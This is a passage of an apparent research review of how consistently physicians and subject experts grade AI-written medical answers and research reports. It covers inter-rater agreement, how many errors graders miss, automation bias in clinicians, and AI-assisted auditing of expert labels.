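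If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning age, pregnancy or other medicines, one physician may imagine a healthy adult and accept a direct answer, while another may think of a patient with kidney disease and fail any response that doesn't ask about the user's health. But when the medical evidence is unsettled, both physicians may know this and agree that a good response should say so.

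This explanation seems likely but isn't proven. The comparison didn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, and they split more often on criteria about seeking context than on criteria about hedging, so the criteria, rather than the missing facts, may explain some of the gap. Supplying the missing details would probably help, but most of the splits would remain, because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

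### Agreement in other studies

Two other studies have measured agreement on criteria written for a single case, which the HealthBench verdicts don't cover. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the two groups being compared agreed on about 77% of 82,500 pairs of verdicts. In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians who had not written the rubric marked each response independently and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Both percentages are close to HealthBench's 78%, but the kappas are higher because "met" and "not met" verdicts were more evenly balanced.

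These splits had a large effect on individual scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two physicians' scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average. That is slightly more than the 0.21 difference between the mean scores of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, a much weaker model. Random differences partly cancel over many cases, so a model's average is more dependable than its score on a single case.

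Agreement seems to be lower when physicians rate broad qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. They had first spent 90 minutes practising and comparing ratings. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts than about those involving attention-deficit disorder.

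Here, scores depended heavily on who was grading. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted responses that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

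Jafari and colleagues argue that such differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies, and that the average rating represents nobody's view. That may well be true of attitudes to risk. But on this scale, a criterion such as "states that it is an AI" would probably have led the two graders to agree, although someone would still have to decide whether a good answer needs that statement. HealthBench's criteria settle many such questions in advance, which may be one reason physician identity explained so little of the variation there. Three graders are also too few to show how common such large differences are.

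Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians on 56 outputs in *MedHELM*, a set of 35 medical benchmarks. This overstates how closely individual clinicians agree, because they first standardised each clinician's ratings, which removes differences in strictness, and then used a version of the statistic that describes the mean of several raters. If that mean was over two raters, the value for one clinician would be about 0.27.

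Clinicians can disagree even on whether an error matters. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in AI answers and asked 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, whether each error would change diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each answer, and they agreed on 69% of answers. Because reviewers said yes in 80% of reviews, chance alone would produce 68% agreement.

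Physicians can agree very closely when the task is narrow. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to mark answers to exam questions as right or wrong, using the official answer. Agreement on a small set of control questions was 0.92 (kappa) after the researchers excluded one outlying expert.

| Study | What the graders judged | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
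|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Shared criteria | 78% | Kappa about 0.38 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Criteria for one case | about 77% | Kappa about 0.54 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Criteria for one case | 76% | Kappa 0.51 |
| Farrow and colleagues | Whether an error matters | 69% | Kappa about 0.03 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Overall ratings | – | ICC 0.43, mean of raters |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight broad scales | – | ICC 0.09 to 0.30, one rater |
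| Lasik and colleagues | Answers against an official key | – | Kappa 0.92 |

The kappas marked "about" come from applying the usual formula to the published rates.

### When a model agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians matched one another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. The agreement rates given earlier imply a score of about 0.69 for two physicians, so OpenAI's comparison seems sound.

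GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians doesn't show that it is accurate, or even that it is as accurate as a physician. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and physicians make independent mistakes. If two physicians agree 78% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A model that also agrees with each physician 78% of the time could be right in anywhere from 65% of cases, if it repeats the physician's mistakes and adds its own, to 91%, if it avoids the physician's mistakes.

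In this example, a perfect grader would agree with each physician 87% of the time, while two physicians would agree with each other 78% of the time. Physician disagreement does limit how high a grader can score, but that limit is probably higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score largely to such a limit.

Similar agreement scores can also hide a systematic difference in strictness. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's average macro F1 against the two physician groups was 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 between the groups. Yet GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51% and 54%. Replacing the physicians with GPT-5.1 would therefore lower scores by about 15 points, even if the answers stayed the same.

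MedHELM shows that agreeing with clinicians as closely as they agree with each other can be weak evidence that an automated grader could replace them. A jury of three language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians, and Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury could stand in for clinician raters. But BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, also exceeded the clinicians' figure, reaching 0.44 on the same outputs, though it cannot assess whether a dose is safe. The jury's confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.69, and the jury did worse than the clinicians on one of the two benchmarks tested.

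Comparisons with an adjudicated key can also favour the model because the model is compared with corrected verdicts, while each physician is compared with another physician who can be wrong. Hisada and colleagues tested nine model graders against verdicts that a further review had settled. All nine had a higher F1 (0.80 to 0.85) than the two physicians had with each other (0.76), although one did worse than the physicians on whole-case scores. By the same arithmetic as before, physicians who agree 76% of the time would each match a perfect key about 86% of the time, roughly as often as the best model.

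A fairer test compares both a model and a single physician against the same panel. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) did this for judgments of whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. It reports a kappa of 0.81 between a jury of ten models and the majority of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, and finding a stated fact in a summary is easier than judging whether advice is sound.

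Finally, a grader can mark every criterion correctly and still give a good answer a bad score if the criteria are wrong. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench criteria that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice, and one rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advice to stop the same medicine. A rubric can also omit the error that matters most. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, a hundredfold overdose left an answer's score essentially unchanged.

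## How many errors do clinicians miss in long AI text?

Graders have to notice for themselves any error that their rubric doesn't list. Cecil and Freedman tested in detail how often graders notice such errors. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, written by three models. For 140 of the answers, the model was prompted to slip in a factual error.

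The mixed group of first-round graders looked for errors, followed by GPT-5. After that, 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed, went to adjudication, where a medical expert and a fact-checker reviewed each one. Cecil and Freedman hired 21 general practitioners as the medical experts through an online recruitment platform, paid them $130 an hour, and asked them to answer from what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers had to look for evidence from trusted sources, such as large hospitals and government health agencies.

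### What the first round missed

The first-round graders agreed 85% of the time (alpha about 0.15), but almost all of that agreement came from passages that neither grader had flagged, and many of those passages seem to have contained errors. In 70% of the comparisons between a first-round grader and a medical expert, the expert found an error in a passage the grader had passed. In fewer than 3%, the grader had flagged a passage in which the expert found no error.

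If the medical experts were right, the average first-round grader found 21% of the errors. With the fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard, the figure is 20%. The three groups of graders differed a good deal:

| First-round graders | Number of people | Recall of errors | Share of their flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 22% | 89% |
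| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% | 80% |

These figures use the medical experts' verdicts. The fact-checkers' verdicts give almost the same recall for each group, including 11% for the medical professionals.

Surprisingly, the people with the most training found the fewest errors. One likely reason is that students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for every answer, while medical professionals could rely on memory. Haste is not an obvious explanation, since the medical professionals were paid by the hour and chose when to work. The groups also graded different passages, which were not randomly assigned, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that recall was low.

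GPT-5 found 71% of what the medical experts judged to be errors. This result somewhat favours GPT-5, because its own flags helped decide which passages the experts reviewed. In nine fresh runs, its median recall was 67%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose flags played no part in selecting the passages, reached 59%. Both models found a much larger share of the errors than the human graders did, but neither could have replaced them entirely, because GPT-5 also missed errors that people had caught.

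On passages where the first-round graders were unanimous, only 2% of GPT-5's flags matched an error the graders had marked. A developer who treated those unanimous verdicts as ground truth would have rejected the model for raising false alarms, but medical experts later upheld most of these apparent false alarms during adjudication.

### Following a passage through the stages

In one case, the question was whether a teenager's cramps and greasy stools after fatty food meant that a treatment wasn't working. In one passage of its answer, the chatbot listed inflammatory bowel disease as a possible cause. It wrote that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis could stop the gut from absorbing food properly and lead to greasy stools.

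The passage went to the adjudicators because GPT-5 had flagged its grouping of the two diseases as an error. The reason given was that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically doesn't cause fatty stools.

The medical expert at first saw no error. After reading the comment, the expert changed the verdict to a major error, explaining that the colon is well past the part of the gut where absorption happens. The fact-checker first asked for more research, then found a Cleveland Clinic page on fatty stools that listed Crohn's disease as a cause. The fact-checker then searched for a link with ulcerative colitis, found nothing useful, and recorded the claim as a fabrication.

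Both verdicts therefore went into the dataset as "error". The expert's anatomical reason is good, so the comment probably did point out something the expert had overlooked. The severity is more doubtful, because a "major" error was supposed to hinder the patient's actions or understanding, and it's hard to see what this parent would have done differently.

The adjudicators sometimes disagreed. A first-round grader objected to one answer's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue and dizziness. The fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospitals' websites and recorded an error, but the medical expert considered it a possible complication and did not. Hospital pages for patients tend to list common symptoms, so the fact-checker may have treated the omission as evidence against the claim. Across all the comparisons,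 a medical expert and a fact-checker agreed 73% of the time, while two medical experts agreed 81% of the time.

Graders can agree that a passage contains an error but disagree about what the error is. One answer stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake. GPT-5 flagged this as an overstatement, and the fact-checker found a children's hospital leaflet that recommended 30–50% more calories than other teenagers need. The medical expert thought many children did need two to three times the usual amount, but still marked the passage as a major error, apparently because of other mistakes in it.

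### Could the true recall be much higher?

Passages entered the pool because someone or something had already suspected an error in them. Cecil and Freedman did not have the adjudicators review a random sample of unsuspected passages, so nobody knows how often the adjudicators would have found "errors" in sound text. The instructions also gave the two groups opposite expectations. First-round graders read that many, if not most, passages would be accurate, while the adjudicators read that some reviewers had noticed problems. However, the pool left out almost every error that nobody had suspected, and counting those would lower everyone's recall.

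The comments are a more serious problem. Medical experts recorded an error in 65% of their initial judgements and in another 20% after reading the comments. At that second step, they were asked to assume that the comments were correct. An expert who took this literally would have judged what followed from GPT-5's objection without deciding whether it was true.

If none of the errors that experts accepted only after reading comments were real, and first-round graders had missed all of them, average recall would rise from 21% to roughly 27%. The correction might need to be larger, because experts could go back and change their first answers, and the comments may also have influenced some of the 65%.

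The medical experts who adjudicated also used a broader definition of error than the first-round graders. Cecil and Freedman had told first-round graders that they didn't need to verify references, but told the medical experts that a non-existent publication could count as a minor error. Among the passages that the medical experts judged wrong, 21% had a comment about citations, 22% had one about missing information, and 51% had one about other medical content, such as wrong symptoms or made-up treatments. A passage could have more than one kind of comment. Some of the apparent misses were therefore problems that first-round graders had been told they didn't need to check, but checking the other medical content was part of their task.

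The 21% average comes from a mixed group and shouldn't be quoted as clinicians' recall. The clinicians alone caught 12% of the adjudicated errors, but there were only eight of them. Even so, their true recall would be 50% only if about three-quarters of those errors were spurious and the clinicians had flagged none of the spurious ones. The exact figure is uncertain, but it seems unlikely that these clinicians caught most of the errors.

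### Rechecking another dataset

Cecil and Freedman then used GPT-5 and the medical experts to recheck MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. Experts had already labeled the errors in MedExpert, but most answers had only one reviewer. The recheck covered 124 passages where GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels.

GPT-5 flagged an error that the dataset did not record in 65 of the passages, and the medical experts agreed with 51 of these (78%). One answer described bleeding after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb, as normal. The expert marked this as a major error because a patient who believed it might not report a warning sign. Another passage of the same answer wrongly described the patient as lying with her feet in stirrups, but the expert thought this error was too minor to matter.

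In the other 59 passages, MedExpert's annotators had marked errors that GPT-5 had not. The medical experts agreed with the annotators on only 32 of these passages (54%). In one rejected case, an annotator had objected that a pregnancy scan cannot detect every abnormality, but the passage never claimed that it could. The annotators seem to have missed some real errors and marked some false ones, although the experts upheld a larger share of the suspected missed errors.

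These percentages apply only to disputed passages, so they can't be turned into an error rate for MedExpert as a whole. Its annotators were also looking mainly for mistakes that could harm a patient, and may have seen the stirrups but not marked them. For this reason, Cecil and Freedman say the recheck is not an audit. The recheck does make it less likely that the first-round graders in MDHJudgments were unusually careless.

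### Replies that physicians check and send

Many clinicians now routinely check AI text. Some health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and the physician can edit the draft, send it unchanged or write a new reply. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this task that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors.

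On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. PcMED Project mentions no time limit, so the result can't simply be attributed to a deadline.

A recall of one-third is close to what the *BMJ* reviewers achieved with planted errors, although the reviewers were looking for faults and the physicians were trying to answer patients. Most of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy (90%) and accurate (70%). A physician may also have noticed a flaw and decided it wasn't worth correcting, which the simulation would have counted as a miss.

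Such drafts also contain errors that researchers did not plant. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians, in which AI drafts added errors and unnecessary detail.

Physicians seem to rely on drafts less in real clinics than the simulation might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports 19.4% use of the drafts among 75 professionals, based on audit logs from a large New York health system. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that uptake was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. An edit that shortens a draft or changes its tone can still leave a wrong dose in place. Low uptake limits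 how many errors reach patients, but it doesn't show that the clinicians who use drafts check them well.

### Overlooking an error and deferring to the model

A physician can let an error through by overlooking it or by deferring to the model. Overlooking can happen when a physician skims a sentence that would have looked wrong on a careful reading. Deferring means accepting the model's statement over one's own judgement, or without forming a judgement. Researchers call excessive deference to a machine "automation bias". Pointing a physician to the sentence with the error helps with overlooking, but may do little for someone who trusts the model more than themselves.

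The simulation of patient messages can't separate the two, because it did not record what each physician would have written without a draft. MDHJudgments contains some indirect evidence that clinicians overlook errors. The general practitioners who adjudicated worked from memory, which the first-round medical professionals were also allowed to do. About three-quarters of the judgements that ended in a verdict of error had already reached that verdict at the first step. Directing a physician's attention to one suspicious passage seems to make a big difference, although expecting an error may account for part of that difference.

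Researchers can measure deference more easily when they control the advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

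The radiologists probably didn't just overlook these errors, since they had to look at each image to rate it. Experience helped, but even the best readers were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions. However, the suggestions were short categories, and none of the studies in the review directly tested whether fluent AI prose makes readers defer more.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with longer AI advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According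 to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received unaltered advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some faulty advice. Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice, and the two groups scored 84.9% and 73.3% respectively.

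These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had sound advice. If physicians in the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, 29 points lower than the first group. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the groups was 18.3 points, which by the same reasoning implies a drop of about 37 points on the cases with planted errors.

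Deference may not explain all of that drop. The comparison group had good advice, so the physicians with faulty recommendations also lost whatever help good ones would have given. A trial with an unaided group would show how much good advice helps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians had 60 minutes for up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. If good advice helps that little, bad advice caused most of the drop in the Pakistani trial. But the two trials used different physicians, and those in the 2024 trial had to query the model themselves.

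*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites more direct evidence from a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below baseline. The problem also predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In a tenth of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

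Physicians don't always defer to the model, though, and sometimes they would do better if they did. In the 2024 trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians who could consult it scored almost no higher than those who couldn't. Deference can't explain that result, so the physicians must have failed to ask for the model's best answers or declined to follow them.

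There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison did not separately examine the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and it would be unlikely to detect physicians accepting an occasional bad recommendation.

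## Can researchers verify long AI reports in their own field?

"Deep research" systems are language models that search the literature and write reports of several pages with citations. A single report can contain hundreds of checkable claims. Scientists who check these reports might get better results than physicians who grade a chatbot's answers, because physicians often work from memory, while scientists can look up the sources and may already know some of them.

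### Specialists on their own questions

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave their graders close to ideal conditions. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with a first-author publication in their area. They chose students over professors because senior researchers in pilot checks had often paid less attention to fine detail. Each student wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well. Three deep research systems answered two questions each, and the student kept whichever of each system's two reports they felt more confident about checking.

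Checking every claim would have taken too long, so Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 claims per report. They favoured claims that were central to the argument or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful. The students searched for evidence and marked each sentence as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

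About a quarter of the items were test claims with known answers. The researchers planned to include one true claim for every four falsified ones. The true claims were narrow statements that a model, and then a person, had confirmed against the cited source. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports to copy mistakes they had seen deep research systems make, such as attributing a finding to the wrong paper or dropping a qualification.

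A report on farm soils gave a figure of about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells. The researchers changed this to one per 300. A soil scientist would surely question a figure of one per three, but would probably have to find the source to tell whether 300 or 1,000 was correct. Finding it would be harder because the altered sentence, as printed, lacks the original's link to a source.

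Working alone, the students classified 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

### A score below that of rejecting everything

The final test set had 143 hidden claims, of which 120 were false. A grader who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, or 80% at the planned ratio. The students did much worse, but they had no reason to reject everything, since only 27% of the other claims in their batches turned out to be unsupported.

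Only 23 of the 143 hidden claims were true, so the score mostly reflects how many errors the students caught. They judged 87 claims correctly, which means they caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they accepted every true claim, and 87 (73%), if they rejected every true claim. The actual rate is probably closer to 53%, since a specialist should be able to confirm most narrow statements with a good citation.

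Even 53% is well above the share of planted errors that the *BMJ* reviewers found, which was about 30%. But those reviewers had to find faults in a whole paper, while the students judged one selected sentence at a time.

Accuracy on an ordinary report would also likely differ from 60.8%. If 27% of a report's claims are wrong, a grader who accepts every true claim and catches 53% of the errors would grade about 87% of the claims correctly but miss nearly half of the errors.

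### Letting a model dispute the label

Huang and colleagues then treated the students' labels as provisional, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. A model checks the same claims by searching the literature. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with evidence and an explanation. The student compares this with the reasons for the current label and, if the model's case is stronger, replaces the label with the model's verdict. The researchers score the model only after this review, using the revised labels.

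They ran three such audits after the initial round, each with a stronger challenger. The first challenger was an agent built on GPT-4.1. The second and third were the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. The students knew that both they and the models made mistakes, but not how good each model was. The students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% in the initial round to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% in the three audits.

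The three audits together took about a third of the total expert time. The students labeled 621 claims in the first round, but only 361, 247 and 182 needed work in the audits. Reviewing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given almost the same final accuracy, 89.5%. The whole project, including a separate set of computer science reports, took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

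### Judgement or deference?

The students might have improved because they weighed the evidence well, or because they adopted the verdicts of a better checker. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of decisions on the hidden claims, whose totals match the first audit. Converted from percentages to counts, it looks like this:

| Student at first | Model | Student after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
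| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The model alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%. If the students had copied all its answers, they would have gained 17 correct answers, but they gained 28. Copying could therefore account for about three-fifths of the improvement, and the rest came from being selective about when to follow the model. Students switched their answer in 32 of the 40 cases where the model was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where the model was wrong and they were right.

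Huang and colleagues interpret that as good judgement, but most of the hidden claims were false, so always being sceptical could have worked about as well. If the disputed claims had the same mix of true and false as the rest, a student who always took the more sceptical side would have been right about 84% of the time. The students were right in 51 of the 63 disputes, or 81%. The breakdown doesn't separate true claims from false ones, so it can't show whether the students judged the evidence or just became more suspicious. A hidden test with equal numbers of true and false claims would help to settle this.

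The students also got to reconsider each disputed claim, and no comparison group rechecked claims without a model's help. The later audits have no similar breakdown. The final challenger was much stronger than the first, so simple deference might explain more of the later gains.

The 16 claims that both sides got wrong stayed wrong, because the procedure depends on disagreement. Medical adjudication has the same blind spot.

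Huang and colleagues also had models audit one another. Every pairing was more accurate than the audited model alone, and it made little difference whether the stronger model was the auditor or the challenger. Choosing between two explained verdicts may be easier than reaching one from scratch, and may not require a specialist.

### Few students and artificial errors

The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students at three reports each. One careless student could have lowered the average considerably. When Huang and colleagues checked their results by repeatedly resampling the reports, the gain from the last audit remained, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. But three reports checked by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The experiment is good evidence that some specialists miss many subtle errors, but weak evidence that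 60% is a general ceiling.

The planted errors seem to have been real errors, though they may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the students the hidden claims and how each was made, and the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

Some evidence concerns errors that nobody planted. In ExpertQA, an older dataset, specialists wrote questions and judged the models' answers sentence by sentence. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 sampled labels. Huang and colleagues set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim, and had experts in the closest fields relabel 30 of the rest without seeing either verdict. These experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the kind of system under test, but the results still suggest that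 ExpertQA's one-time expert labels did badly on these disputed sentences.

Experts can disagree about whether a claim is correct even when they have the right source. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked facts from AI-written conclusions against a full systematic review. They spent about six minutes on each fact and agreed on 69% of the verdicts (kappa 0.52). When they only had to decide whether an AI conclusion covered a given fact, they agreed 83% of the time. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators verified claims in AI news reporting, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.39.

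### Ranking whole reports

Developers often ask experts which of several reports is best, rather than whether each claim is true. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues studied this practice at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users, in which an LLM judge scores each report. They hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four were computer scientists and one was a mathematician who had graded computer science material before.

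The annotators read three reports on the same question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. Two annotators ranked each set, and Hwang and colleagues split the rankings into 600 pairs of reports. The two annotators agreed on 55.0% of pairs. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, kappa would be about 0.3.

Many of the disagreements may have been mild, because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a full disagreement when one annotator declared a tie and the other chose a winner. They write that giving half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement were of this kind. Full credit could produce 82.9%, which would mean the annotators chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

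Agreement also depended on which systems the annotators were comparing. It was 73.1% when they compared a strong system with a weak one, but 55.3% when they compared the two best. This is consistent with graders having the most trouble with close cases, as the conference committees did.

This makes it hard to compare agreement across benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues collected the published figures for similar ones, including OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchGym, all of which also asked experts to choose between reports:

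| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | Kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.72 |

ScholarQA-CS2 has the lowest agreement between experts, but its annotators weren't necessarily less careful. If a benchmark doesn't allow ties, chance agreement is about 50%, so 68% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.36, close to the figure for ScholarQA-CS2. The number of systems compared doesn't fully explain the differences in agreement, since DeepResearchGym compared the most systems and still had very high agreement, perhaps because its systems differed more in quality.

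A high percentage can also come from a loose definition of agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about published cancer research. At least two of the three chose the same option 92% of the time, but alpha was 0.34. On a question with only two options, at least two of three experts would always choose the same one.

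### Judging separate qualities

An overall ranking doesn't show why an annotator preferred a report. In a second exercise, the annotators also rated how well each report covered what they expected, marked irrelevant passages, and checked whether citations supported five to eight central claims. This raised the time for a three-way comparison to 90 minutes. Only one annotator judged each set of reports, so the results show how well experts agreed with the LLM judge but not how well they agreed with each other.

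The annotators did this under two conditions. In the "near-expert" condition, four of them each chose five existing questions close to their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

| LLM judge's score for | Overall preference, near-expert | Separate rating, near-expert | Separate rating, deep-expert |
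|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Claims backed by citations | 43.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claim | 53.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| All four combined | 65.0% | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Agreement on coverage more than doubled when annotators rated coverage directly. This makes sense, because someone may prefer a report for its citations even if another covers more. Annotators also seemed to want different things. One annotator's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to citations.

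Separate ratings can therefore show why experts disagree, but not which quality matters most. Scientists judging comments from peer reviews had a similar difficulty in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. The gap partly reflects chance agreement, because the kappas, which correct for chance, were almost equal (0.28 and 0.31).

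### Closer knowledge of the question

Deep experts agreed with the LLM judge less than near-experts did on the combined score, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a true specialist. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The near-expert figures come from 60 pairs and the deep-expert figures from 75, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two comparisons also used different questions, and one of the systems was different. On relevance, deep experts agreed with the judge more than near-experts did.

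A follow-up gives better evidence that closer knowledge of a topic changes how people grade. Hwang and colleagues took 20 reports with large disagreements and showed the annotators 151 places where the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where available. The annotators could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their answer only 15–17% of the time, but near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

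The switches suggest that a grader from a neighbouring speciality is more likely to repeat the model's assessment. But as with the medical experts who changed their verdicts after reading comments, the switches alone don't show who was right.

Huang and colleagues had a similar impression from their pilot work. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about models that retrieve documents, and a retrieval specialist had the same trouble with reinforcement learning, though both topics belong to the same small field. A second annotator whose knowledge didn't quite match the topic often deferred to the first, so pooling several graders may raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Huang and colleagues give no numbers for these observations.

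### What specialists notice

Experts in a subject don't necessarily remember every detail of its literature. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten NASA scientists to judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written. All ten noticed, without prompting, that the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, apparently because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong.

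When the scientists went through a checklist of possible errors, eight reported invented citation details. They already had the knowledge to recognise these mistakes but hadn't thought to look for them. The answers were short and came from a small, older model. The figures count scientists rather than errors, so they can't be converted into a recall rate. Still, even an author doesn't reliably check a reference that looks plausible.

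Expertise is more useful for deciding what a good answer should contain. In an earlier stage of the same project, an answer about testing a microphone array described one pre-deployment test but left out the main test. The model's developer noted only that the answer lacked important detail. The scientist knew which test was missing and that it had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. Checking every citation wouldn't have revealed either fact.

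## How often are expert-written and expert-checked question sets wrong?

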